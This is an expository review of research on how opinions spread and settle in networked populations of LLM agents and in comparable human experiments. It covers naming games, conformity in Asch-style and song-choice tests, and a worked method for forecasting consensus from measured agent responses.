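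Three of the four LLMs agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other and slowest when each had only four neighbours. For QwQ-32B, consensus was between 1.3 and 12.2 times slower with four neighbours than when everyone could meet, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours it was at most 1.8 times slower, so a modest number of links worked almost as well as a complete network. For Llama 3.1, the order varied between word pairs and was reversed for three of them.

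A sparse network also made agreement possible in one case with Llama agents. Populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but they always agreed when each agent had four lasting neighbours. Passaro and colleagues then kept each agent's number of neighbours the same but reshuffled the links before every meeting, and the agents never agreed. Having few neighbours was therefore not enough, and the agents had to meet the same ones repeatedly. On a very uneven network, agreement was rare with 1,000 agents and absent in larger populations. No network reliably produced agreement on a second difficult pair, "more" and "less".

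This is the opposite of what happens in the ring of six, where reshuffling ends a split that fixed neighbours would preserve. But fixed neighbours also slow down populations that would agree anyway. In 42 combinations of LLM and word pair that always ended in consensus, reshuffling cut the time to consensus by a median of 14%, and by 45% for the ten slowest. Passaro and colleagues suggest that agents with the same few partners settle on local agreements, which then conflict with those elsewhere. For "young" and "old", such local agreements may be a necessary first step towards consensus.

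### Does the network decide which option wins?

A fixed network rarely changed the outcome in the naming game. In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but always lost when each agent had four neighbours. The reversal became more reliable as the population grew, so chance does not explain it.

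The results for the Gemini agents show even more clearly that a network can determine how quickly agents agree without determining what they agree on. DeGroot's model predicts that they will settle on a weighted average of their starting opinions, in which well-placed agents count for more. This forecast was right about the final category ("for", "neutral" or "against") 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. Populations that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while discussions of veganism tended to move in its favour. Predicting the final opinion would have required knowing the LLM's bias as well as the network.

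*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports more broadly, from tests of eight LLMs in October 2026, that the choice of network hardly affects the result. Populations on four of the LLMs, including Qwen2.5 7B, became confident of false claims on every network because small shifts in single exchanges added up. The title goes too far as a general rule, since whether the Llama agents could agree at all depended on whether they had lasting neighbours. It does fit populations in which all agents drift the same way, because they will then reach much the same result on any connected network.

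A network has more influence when it keeps opposing camps apart. In 2026, Cau and colleagues tested 100 agents, half of whom strongly agreed that a rebuilt ship was still the same ship and half of whom strongly disagreed. They varied homophily, which is how strongly links favour agents with the same starting opinion, from 0, where agents linked to the other camp, to 1, where they linked to their own. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved quickly towards agreement with the statement when homophily was low. At full homophily, the camps broke up much more slowly, and several opinions remained after 100 rounds.

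In Cau and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 3 4B, the population stayed split half and half on every network. Had they tested only the most divided network, they might have wrongly attributed the split to its links. When the prompt included the distribution of opinions among an agent's neighbours, the population shifted towards agreement at low homophily, but the original split remained almost intact at full homophily. Gemma agents mostly changed their minds when most of their neighbours were closer to their opponent's view than to their own.

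Even so, these populations did not follow a majority rule. When only 10% of the Llama agents started in favour and the prompt described their neighbours' opinions, agreement with the statement became the dominant view on every network except the fully homophilous one. Among Gemma agents, the small minority grew substantially only when homophily was 0. Each level of homophily used a single network, so chance features of its layout may have affected the smaller differences.

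### Which agents have the most influence

Inflexible agents are most effective in well-connected positions. Passaro and colleagues started naming-game populations of 10,000 in consensus on one word and added agents that always used the other, which they call committed agents. They looked for the smallest share that overturned the consensus in at least half the runs. These are the medians across LLMs and word pairs:

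| Network | Best-connected agents | Random agents | Least-connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven degrees | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Nearly equal degrees | 6% | 13% | 15% |

Part of this advantage comes from how the simulation chose who would meet. It selected every link with equal probability, so an agent with 50 neighbours took part in ten times as many meetings as one with five. When all agents speak equally often, well-connected ones may have a smaller advantage.

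The 16% for random agents is close to the 17% in Galam and Jacobs's model, but probably by coincidence. In fully connected populations, the medians for individual LLMs ranged from 0.2% to 44%, depending on which word was under attack. The effect of the network also differed between LLMs. To displace the word that Phi-4 agents preferred, random inflexible agents had to make up 29% of a fully connected population, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the share rose from 24% to 31%. Testing a fully connected population can therefore overstate or understate how robust a networked one is.

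In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, inflexible agents mostly prevented agreement without winning others over. When they made up 10% of the population, they moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama and from 91% to 10% for Mistral. The difference from naming games may arise because agents in those games earn points for matching, which gives them a reason to join a persistent minority.

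A central agent can also mislead others who hold better information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, studied this in July 2026, mainly with Qwen2.5 7B. Each source has a score, which depends on how much an agent hears from it and how central it is. The source's weight is proportional to

score^(1/w)

where w is the width of attention. If two sources score 0.6 and 0.4, their weights are 60% and 40% at w = 1. At w = 0.1 the first source gets 98%, and at w = 10 the two are nearly equal.

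Liu and colleagues proved that when attention is narrow, with nearly all of it going to two dominant sources, the group's estimate contains no more information than eight independent opinions, however many agents there are. Wide attention makes full use of everyone's information only if all agents have the same number of links. For a group in which 23 agents are linked only to one central agent, their formula gives the equivalent of fewer than four independent opinions.

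In one test, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the central agent was confidently wrong. The researchers chose whose messages each agent's prompt included, and including more agents' messages raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. The agents had followed the central agent even though their own clues pointed elsewhere, which is herding. This failure disappeared when the researchers removed the misleading source. The result shows the danger of prompts that contain only the most prominent agents' messages, but it does not measure how narrowly an LLM attends to a complete set of messages.

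### When a vote settles each agent's verdict

In January 2026, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, combined LLM answers with a voting formula. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. In each round, every agent gave a verdict y, which was 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and a confidence p between 0 and 1. A program then calculated a score for agent i:

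s_i = (α p_i y_i + (1 − α) × sum of p_j y_j over neighbours j) / (α p_i + (1 − α) × sum of p_j over neighbours j)

The agent's official verdict became "false" if the score was at least 0.5. The parameter α sets how much the agent's own answer counts. When all agents are equally confident and α = 0.5, the formula reduces to the same majority vote as Hegselmann and Krause's rule does with only two opinions. At α = 0.75, an agent's own answer counts as much as those of three neighbours, so two equally confident neighbours can never overrule it, but five out of six can.

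For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Neighbours | Rounds to consensus, α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 70% | 79% | 78% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| 6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 74% | 85% | 80% |

Groups agreed faster, and usually somewhat more accurately, when agents had more neighbours, with similar patterns for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The gains in accuracy are uncertain because Han and colleagues say only that their standard errors are below nine percentage points. The times to agreement cover only groups that agreed within the ten-round limit.

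In the α = 1 column, the agents agreed fastest of all, which is puzzling because the formula then ignores their neighbours and sets s_i to the agent's own verdict. Han and colleagues call these agents fully independent, but the prompt showed each one its neighbours' previous verdicts, confidence and reasons before asking for a new answer. The LLM could therefore follow the others before the formula was applied. A control without the neighbours' reports would show how much of the agreement came from this influence and how much from the LLM's own answers.

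At α = 0, the program discards an agent's own answer and uses only its neighbours'. All agents update at once, so neighbours can swap verdicts as they do on the alternating ring, which may help explain why agreement took longest at this setting. Some social influence also reaches an agent through its prompt, so α doesn't measure the total, and fitting the formula alone would miss that part.

More connections also increased the risk of confident mistakes, even though average accuracy rose. In one example, seven fully connected agents considered whether spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly answered "false" and three answered "true", all with confidence between 0.55 and 0.63. After three rounds, all seven answered "true", with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80.

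A majority vote in the first round would have produced the correct answer. The formula could not have switched any of the four correct agents to the wrong answer then, whatever the value of α, because the other three correct agents had more combined confidence than the three mistaken ones. The agents must have changed their own answers after reading the reports, which included the plausible idea that a spider might run towards a person as the nearest cover. No one could have predicted from the network or the vote count that this argument would persuade the agents.

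## How does opinion change in LLM agents differ from opinion change in people?

In the closest comparison so far, most LLM agents followed the crowd further than people did, and their populations recovered less reliably from a poor start. Neither the bounded-confidence model nor Galam's majority-rule model describes people exactly. People seldom ignore every opinion that differs from their own by more than a fixed amount, and they follow majorities much less strictly than Galam's model assumes. In some respects, LLM agents fit the models' assumptions better than people do.

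### Do people ignore distant opinions?

Psychologists can test for a confidence bound by showing someone a single opinion and measuring the response. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. Each person gave an estimate and a confidence from 1 to 6, saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could then revise. People kept their estimate in 53% of cases, moved part of the way toward the other estimate in 43% and adopted it in 4%.

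People influenced each other most when their estimates were moderately far apart. When the two estimates differed by less than about 30%, people mostly kept their own and tended to become more confident in it. When they differed by 30% to 110%, most people compromised with a partner who was at least as confident as they were. Above 110%, influence weakened, though most people still compromised if the partner was markedly more confident.

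The fading resembles a confidence bound with a gradual cutoff. At short range, the behaviour is closer to Martins's rule. It does not fit the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which agents always average their opinions with those closest to their own and have no level of confidence that could rise. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, ran a similar experiment with 85 people and 20 questions. According to Starnini and colleagues, the difference in confidence determined how those people responded, and the difference of opinion hardly mattered.

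Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, used issues without a correct answer. In their first experiment, 89 students rated their opinions from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion on an issue and rated their own again. Over 617 such exchanges, the average shift towards the other person grew almost in a straight line with distance. These are the shifts that their fitted equation gives, beside the Hegselmann-Krause prediction for two people with ε = 30:

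| Distance between the opinions | Average shift, fitted to the experiment | Hegselmann-Krause rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 17 | 0 |

The averages hide how many people do not change their opinion at all. In a second experiment, with 100 people and live partners, 58% kept their opinion after seeing their partner's, 35% moved towards it and 7% moved away. Takács and colleagues also tried to make people dislike their partners, for example by revealing that a partner had refused to cooperate in a game, but the share moving away rose only to 9%. This was a weak test of dislike, because the average rating of the partner fell only from 60 to 57, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

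The two studies may differ on distant opinions because a very different answer to a factual question is probably wrong, which is a good reason to discount it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Takács and colleagues cite a factual experiment that also found a straight-line relationship. The scales also differ, since one estimate can be ten times another, while opinions rated from 0 to 100 can be at most 100 points apart.

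Other evidence is more favourable to bounded confidence. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment on wealth redistribution in which people moved closer to peers they perceived as similar to themselves. They also report weak signs of repulsion in a follow-up to Takács and colleagues' work, but only where people disagreed strongly and also differed ideologically. On the whole, people resemble the LLM agents that move towards distant opinions or stay put, and a sharp cutoff at ε describes neither group well.

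### Do people copy majorities more than proportionally?

As *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* explains, a majority does not grow when each individual copies one person picked at random. In this process, known as the voter model, a 60% majority stays at 60% on average. A majority grows only if people adopt its view with a probability greater than its share of the population, for example by asking three others and joining the larger side. The voter model's adoption curve has the same slope at an even split as the curve for β = 1, the boundary between disorder and a lasting majority.

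Researchers often write the chance of switching to an option as y^α, where y is the share of others who hold it. If 40% choose A and α = 2, about 10% of the population switch to A in a round and 14% switch away, so the minority shrinks. With α = 0.5, about 38% switch to A and 31% switch away, so the minority grows. Starnini and colleagues report that psychologists disagree about whether α is above or below 1 in people. Bibb Latané's social impact theory implies an α below 1, because each additional person adds less influence than the one before. Theories of conformist learning put α above 1.

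In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) tested 255 people in four experiments. In one, 57 people looked at two shapes for four seconds and decided whether they were the same object seen from different angles. They rated their confidence, saw how 4 to 12 others had apparently answered, and decided again. Only people who had seen many answers and were unsure of their own switched more than proportionally to the share of others who disagreed. Even then, clearly more than half of the others had to disagree before they were likely to switch.

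Morgan and colleagues then separated the effect of the others' answers from the effect of the person's own first answer. The effect of the others' answers alone was S-shaped and symmetrical. Going from no support for an answer to unanimous support raised the log-odds of choosing it by about 8.3. In the adoption curve, the same change raises the log-odds by 4β, so β for these people was roughly 2. De Marzo and colleagues found about the same value for GPT-4o in groups of 80, though the tasks were so different that the match may be a coincidence.

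The person's first answer works like the bias h. Take someone with β = 2 and a bias of 0.8 towards their own answer. This person switches 23% of the time if 75% of the others disagree, and 69% of the time if all of them do. Under proportional copying, the rates would be 75% and 100%. Researchers who record only whether people switch would therefore conclude that they conform weakly, even though their response to the majority is steep.

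Outside the laboratory, people's response to a majority looks closer to proportional. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited zoo visitors to answer questions on cards, either in writing or with a drawing, and varied the proportion of written cards on display. Visitors tended to follow what they saw, but they did not favour the more common format beyond its share of the display. A population that responded this way would not reliably move towards consensus.

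*The marginal majority effect* supports a stricter rule, majority vote, under which choices jump at an even split. This reanalysis of experiments with two options found that, for most questions, a slim majority was enough to sway people's choices noticeably. In one dataset, participants learned only which option was ahead, which encourages such a jump, but the effect also appeared where the display did not emphasise the leader. People's responses may combine a small jump when the lead changes with a gradual rise on either side of it.

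### People with a reason to agree

In the experiment most like a network of LLM agents, people chose between two colours and earned money only if everyone agreed within one minute. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, gave each of 36 students a position in a network, with about 5.6 neighbours on average. The students saw only their neighbours' current choices and could switch at any time. Some would earn more if everyone chose red and others if everyone chose blue, usually $1.25 against $0.75 or $1.50 against $0.50.

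The students agreed in 55 of 81 runs, after 44 seconds on average. In 27 of the runs, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students preferred one colour and occupied the best-connected positions. The group agreed in 24 of these runs, always on the minority's colour. A mean-field majority rule predicts that the majority's colour wins. The runs did begin with a rush towards that colour, but the well-connected minority then led the others to switch.

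In the remaining 54 runs, two equal camps had opposed preferences. The camps agreed in 14 of 18 runs when most links were between the camps, but in only 17 of 36 when half or more of the links were within a camp. Across all 81 runs, agreement was most common when one side had a strong preference and the other a weak one (22 of 27), and least common when both had strong preferences (14 of 27).

Few students behaved like Galam's inflexible agents, which never change their opinion. The highest earner won with the preferred colour in 28 of the 55 successful runs and gave way in the other 27. Across the 26 failed runs, there were only 30 cases of a student holding out against every neighbour as time ran out. Most of the failures therefore look like the frozen splits on a fixed network, where each individual has some support from neighbours.

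Kearns and colleagues could partly reproduce the results with a simple rule:

P(A) = w_A f_A / (w_A f_A + w_B f_B)

Here w is what the student would earn from agreement on a colour, and f is the share of neighbours choosing it. If both colours pay the same, the rule is the voter model. A student with the stronger preference chooses the better-paid colour 75% of the time when the neighbours are evenly split, 43% of the time when four out of five disagree, and never when all of them do. Simulated times to agreement correlated at 0.60 with the students' times. The rule is less strict than a majority vote at an even split, but near unanimity it is stricter than the adoption curve, under which an LLM agent can still dissent.

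The students also knew they would be paid only if they all agreed. The LLM agents in the letter experiments and naming games had no such goal. The students' success is therefore poor evidence of whether people are naturally better or worse than LLM agents at reaching consensus.

### Asch's line test with LLMs

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line, after his secret collaborators had all named the same wrong line. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, but about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. A strict majority-rule model predicts 100% conformity in both cases, because a participant with one ally still faces a large majority.

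The adoption curve does better. If there were seven others, a β of about 3.7 and a bias of about 1.1 towards the right answer would reproduce both percentages. Two parameters can always fit two numbers, so this does not confirm the curve. But it shows that one ally can have a large effect when a steep response is combined with strong independent judgement, without a special rule about unanimity.

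The curve can't explain the effect of group size because it depends only on the share of the group holding each opinion. In a unanimous group that share is always 100%, whether the group has one person or ten, so the curve predicts the same conformity for every size. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) reports that human conformity rises quickly with the first few people and levels off after three or four, at an error rate of 30% to 40%.

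Bellina and colleagues gave a version of the test to twelve open LLMs that can read images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Ovis families. Each LLM had to say which of two lines matched a reference line, and two further tasks used colours and numbers of dots instead. The researchers kept only images that the LLM always judged correctly on its own, then added wrong answers from up to ten "participants" to the prompt. They read the chance of a wrong answer from the LLM's output probabilities.

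Most of the LLMs conformed more as the number of wrong answers increased, and some ended up almost always wrong. Only a few of the larger ones levelled off at three or four wrong answers, as people do. Most of these results come from the colour task, the easiest of the three. Qwen2.5 32B, the only LLM for which Bellina and colleagues compare the tasks in detail, had nearly the same conformity curve for lines, colours and dots.

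Dissent within the group reduced conformity in the LLMs, as it does in people. Qwen2.5 32B's conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the answers it was shown were right, and almost disappeared when half were. Conformity rose steeply when the researchers made the task harder by making the two colours more similar.

Some LLMs give way less often than people in such tests. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, even the smallest LLMs conformed slightly less often than Asch's participants, and the largest conformed much less often. How often an LLM conforms depends on the task, how confident the LLM is and how the prompt describes the group.

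Latané's theory makes social influence a function of the number of people, their strength (such as authority or expertise) and their immediacy, or closeness. Bellina and colleagues varied all three in the prompt. Calling the participants "scientists", "judges" or "policemen" raised conformity by about 15% on average compared with the neutral label, while "kids" and "chatbots" lowered it. Telling the LLM that it belonged to the same group as the others raised conformity by up to 60% compared with telling it that it belonged to a different group, even when the groups were identified only by letters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a 1990 version of Asch's test with human participants, in which the conformity rate was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with another.

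Bellina and colleagues conclude that the LLMs follow Latané's theory. All three effects do run in the direction he predicted, but he also predicted that each additional person would matter less than the one before. The LLMs that showed little levelling off between one and ten wrong answers fit that prediction less well.

### Choosing songs in parallel worlds

The Asch test measures one response to answers that the experimenter wrote. Herding in a population also depends on feedback, since each agent's choice becomes part of what the next agent sees. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied this feedback in people with the Music Lab, an online market of 48 unfamiliar songs. In each of two experiments, one group of participants chose songs to download without information about others' choices. Participants in eight other groups, called "worlds", saw how often earlier members of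 their own world had downloaded each song. Songs became popular in one world and not in another, although all the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with 13 LLMs and 48 newly generated songs. An agent read all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Under weak influence, the agent saw the titles in random order, each with its number of earlier recommendations. Under strong influence, it saw the same information with the most recommended songs first.

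The agents' recommendations diverged from their independent judgement about nine times as much as people's downloads did under weak influence, and four times as much under strong influence. These figures are averages over very different LLMs. Reasoning LLMs, which work through a problem in text before answering, diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people did.

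For 12 of the 13 LLMs, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted songs' later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, even under weak influence. Among people, early recommendations were the better predictor only under strong influence.

People's choices also moved toward their independent preferences more reliably than LLMs' choices did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and compared the popularity of songs in each half with their popularity in the independent group. In the human data, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, with increases in 15 of the 16 worlds. For the LLMs, the change went in either direction and averaged about zero under strong influence. With only two options, the adoption curve predicts the same contrast between preferences above and below the critical bias.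 Some of the LLM populations might still have moved toward their independent preferences in longer runs.

Hashemi and colleagues call the human data a qualitative benchmark because the people and the LLM agents did different tasks. People listened to songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four titles. It is hard to judge a song by its title, so a count beside it may have been the most useful information the agents had. When the researchers let the agents pick 12 titles instead of four, divergence fell, but the main pattern remained.

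People also strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most of the LLMs chose almost equally from every position when they saw no counts. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top. If so, people respond to popularity itself even less than it appears, and the gap between them and the LLMs is larger.

### Why a more capable LLM can follow more and herd less

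When the options were two neutral letters, more capable LLMs generally had a higher majority force β. When the options were songs, more capable LLMs herded less. Across the 13 LLMs, the correlation between a general test of ability and divergence under strong influence was −0.85. These findings are compatible because songs, unlike the letters, differ in appeal, and a more capable LLM may be better both at detecting which option is ahead and at judging which is better.

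The adoption curve can represent both abilities. These are two invented LLMs facing an 80% majority:

| LLM | β | Bias h towards the better option | Joins the majority when the options are equal | Joins the majority for the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 1.5 | 0.1 | 86% | 82% |
| More capable | 3 | 0.8 | 97% | 23% |

The more capable LLM follows an uninformative majority more reliably and a mistaken one much less. If a question is too hard for it to tell the options apart, h falls towards zero and the high β makes it very likely to follow the majority. Bellina and colleagues report a similar pattern in their abstract: larger LLMs conform less on simple tasks but remain vulnerable at the limit of their competence. In their discussion, however, they write that LLMs of all sizes behave much alike.

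One result from Bellina and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation, because the LLMs' confidence in the right answer did not consistently predict how well they resisted the group, and some conformed more when they were more confident. But the study measured confidence by the raw score the LLM gave the correct answer. An LLM's choice depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, which h also describes, so this measure could have missed the relevant difference. A direct test would measure β with neutral options and h with unequal ones for the same LLMs.

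### What differs in the update itself

LLM agents differ from people first in memory, because an agent's only record of earlier rounds is what its prompt contains, while people remember their past. When Takács and colleagues gave people further information from the same partner, opinions shifted far less than the first time, which counts against models that give others the same weight in every round. A memoryless LLM agent fits Galam's rule better than a person does, but it breaks the Hegselmann-Krause rule if its prompt leaves out its own current opinion.

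Copies of one LLM also share a preference. De Marzo and colleagues found that on some topics this preference was strong enough to decide the outcome whatever opinions the agents started with. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, observed the effects of shared preference in groups that mixed people with agents running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described an abstract shape and then saw each other's descriptions. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's. The agents also adopted less from their partners than people did in the first half of the rounds.

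When agents made up an eighth of the group, they helped people agree on a human description. At a third, they disrupted agreement, and people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them. At three quarters, the group again agreed strongly, but on the agents' description. Descriptions can vary much more than a choice between A and B, so these proportions can't be used to predict how a vote would go.

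A preference shared by LLM agents pulls their opinions towards one option, an effect that neither the basic bounded-confidence model nor the basic majority-rule model includes. However, identical copies of an LLM fit the assumption that everyone follows the same rule better than people do. Morgan and colleagues found that people ranged from ready conformists to "mavericks", and some of the students studied by Kearns and colleagues were consistently more stubborn than others. The lack of variety among copies can also make a majority weaker evidence that an opinion is correct. Morgan and colleagues prove that a larger consensus is more likely to be right if individuals decide independently and do better than chance. Eight copies that share a mistaken belief do not meet these conditions, even if they have never communicated.

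Wording affects LLM agents in ways that neither model accounts for. Rewording a prompt can change β and h, and Bellina and colleagues' labels changed how much weight agents gave to identical answers, whereas both opinion models give equal weight to every opinion within a group or confidence bound. People violate that assumption too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, they at first resisted descriptions from partners they took to be AI, much as the LLMs discounted "chatbots". Unlike people, most of the LLMs in the song experiment had little preference for the top of an unlabelled list, but putting popular songs first increased divergence for 12 of the 13 LLMs. Agents also read in the prompt that the list was in order of popularity, so they may have responded less to a song's position than to the popularity it indicated.

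An LLM agent can take in many opinions at once. People in Asch's test responded little to additional people after the fourth, whereas most of Bellina and colleagues' LLMs kept responding up to ten, and De Marzo and colleagues' agents read lists of hundreds of opinions. This capacity fits the Hegselmann-Krause model, which sets no limit on the number of opinions averaged, and makes the mean-field assumption more realistic. Galam's model, which uses small discussion groups, describes human conversation better than it describes an agent reading a list.

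Finally, LLM agents can respond to an audience even though they have no reputation to lose. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people think that others may know better, from normative conformity, in which they want to avoid standing out. Most of Bellina and colleagues' LLMs conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see the answer than when it said the answer would stay private, although nothing depended on the audience's opinion. Both opinion models leave reputation out, so they should suit agents without one, but this sensitivity to an audience may make the fit worse.

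*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a test of eight LLMs in which agents held a private belief that differed from their group's apparent view. Removing the goal of fitting in from the original prompt lowered conformity by 14 percentage points on average, but the agents still conformed after the researchers also removed a statement that the others seemed supportive. 80% of agents privately disagreed with the apparent consensus, and agents asked to estimate that share put it 14 to 38 points too low. Galam's rule and the Hegselmann-Krause rule both assume that individuals express the opinions they hold. Agents whose prompts contain only the current verdicts satisfy that assumption almost by definition, since they have no other opinion to hide, but agents with a private belief in the prompt can violate it as people do.

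## How can one forecast the outcome for a given population?

An experimenter can forecast where a population of LLM agents will end up by measuring how one agent responds to every set of verdicts it might see, calculating where that response leads when all agents follow it, and checking the result against a few full runs. The measured response replaces the update rules of the bounded-confidence and majority-rule models, so the experimenter does not have to choose between them. The forecast is most reliable for agents that see only verdicts and have no memory.

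### Measuring a single agent

The experimenter first asks each LLM for its verdict without showing it the others' verdicts. These answers give the baseline for detecting herding, but they don't show how easily an agent changes its answer. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open LLMs in pairs. Two agents independently labelled a text, for example as sarcastic or literal. If they disagreed, one read the other's label and explanation and decided again, and the researchers scored its shift towards the other label from 0 to 1. When labelling alone, Gemma 3 27B repeated its label in all ten runs for nearly every text, yet its average shift on the sarcasm task was 0.89. Across the LLMs and tasks, those that were more consistent alone tended to shift more.

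The second measurement is therefore the response to neighbours. An agent with four neighbours can see zero, one, two, three or four of them on A, so five prompts cover every case, provided that they match the prompt in the full runs word for word. Baumann and Starnini repeated each case 200 times, which would take 1,000 queries here. The response can change with an agent's degree, so a network with varied degrees needs a separate set of measurements for each degree. The number of queries rises with the square of the largest degree, and Baumann and Starnini made about two million per post to cover degrees up to 155. When a reply took no side, they repeated the query, and after five such replies in a row they chose a side at random. They followed the same rule in the full runs, so evasive replies could not cause a mismatch between the measurements and the runs.

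A forecaster can detect a preference for a label or for the first option listed by putting A first in half of the queries and B first in the other half, then swapping the labels in half of each group. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* had agents on a grid answer "yes" or "no" and swapped the two words in half of the runs. The swap almost exactly reversed the outcome for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini, so averaging the two versions cancelled the preference. For Mistral 7B, m was about +1 in one version and −0.5 in the other, so the average was about +0.25. If the full runs will use only one wording, the forecast should use the response to that wording, not the average.

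### A worked example with four neighbours

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. In each of two populations, every agent has four neighbours and no preference between the options. These are the chances that an agent chooses A next:

| Neighbours on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep response | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Shallow response | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

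Let p be the share of the population choosing A. The mean-field prediction treats an agent's four neighbours as a random sample, so the chance that exactly j of them choose A is the binomial probability

C(4, j) p^j (1 − p)^(4 − j)

where C(4, j) is the number of ways to pick j neighbours out of four (1, 4, 6, 4 and 1). If f_j is the chance of choosing A after seeing j neighbours on A, the expected share in the next round is

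p' = f_0(1 − p)⁴ + 4f_1 p(1 − p)³ + 6f_2 p²(1 − p)² + 4f_3 p³(1 − p) + f_4 p⁴

At p = 0.6, the probabilities that an agent sees zero, one, two, three or four neighbours on A are 2.6%, 15.4%, 34.6%, 34.6% and 13.0%. The steep response then gives a new share on A of 62.7%, and the shallow one gives 56%.

To find out whether any slight lead grows, we differentiate p' with respect to p and set p to 1/2. The result is

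slope = (f_3 − f_1) + (f_4 − f_0)/2

For the steep response, the slope is 0.80 + 0.48 = 1.28, so a slight lead grows by about 28% per round. For the shallow response, it is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, so a slight lead shrinks by 40% per round. The boundary between growth and shrinkage is a slope of 1, as it is for β when every agent sees all the others.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
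| Share on A, steep response | 60% | 63% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Share on A, shallow response | 60% | 56% | 54% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For the collective opinion m, the steep response gives m' = 1.28m − 0.32m³. The lead stops growing at m = √(0.28/0.32) ≈ 0.94, so the forecast is near-consensus, with about 97% on one side. The shallow response gives m' = 0.6m, so any lead shrinks and the forecast is disorder.

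The reply to a two–two split, f_2, does not affect the slope, but it shows whether the agents favour one option. If f_2 were 0.6, a population that started evenly split would drift towards A. With 200 queries per case, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.03 for the steep response and 0.05 for the shallow one, so neither forecast would be in doubt, but a measured slope of 1.05 would be too close to 1 to settle the outcome.

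The steep response is close to an adoption curve with β = 2, so the slope would be about 2 instead of 1.28 if every agent saw the whole population. A sample of four often misrepresents a slight majority, so the majority grows more slowly. Itkin describes the general problem that, when a response is curved, the average of the agents' responses differs from the response to the average.

### Why a ring may still behave differently

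Itkin also finds that the error of a mean-field forecast shrinks as the population grows if all agents see the same total, but need not shrink if each sees only its own neighbours. As an extreme case, suppose the agents form a ring made up of one long block of As and one of Bs, and each agent sees the two nearest agents on each side. The binomial formula predicts that 37.5% of agents see a two–two split, but only the four agents at the borders do. With the steep response, those four switch half the time, the agents just behind them 10% of the time and those deeper inside a block 2% of the time. The population can therefore stay divided far longer than the formula predicts.

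A 60% majority on a large ring won't reliably grow to 97% either, because random answers keep starting new blocks. As with the adoption curve at β = 2, the same five percentages imply disorder on the ring but a large majority on a large square grid, even though agents have four neighbours in both. Passaro and colleagues cite a naming-game experiment with a similar result. In it, people reached a shared convention when everyone could meet everyone, but not on a ring or on random networks with four neighbours each.

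The experimenter therefore has to simulate the measured response on the actual network. A program picks an agent, counts its neighbours on A and draws its new verdict with the probability measured for that count. This needs no further LLM queries, so Passaro and colleagues could do 1,000 runs for most of their conditions. The simulation must use the same starting verdicts and updating order as the planned runs.

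### Checking the forecast with full runs

The full runs should start from several splits, including some on each side of any threshold the simulation predicts. A handful of runs can show that a forecast is wrong, but that is too few to estimate a probability precisely. Even if all ten runs end at A, the true chance of ending there could be as low as 74%, because ten runs in a row would still end at A about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

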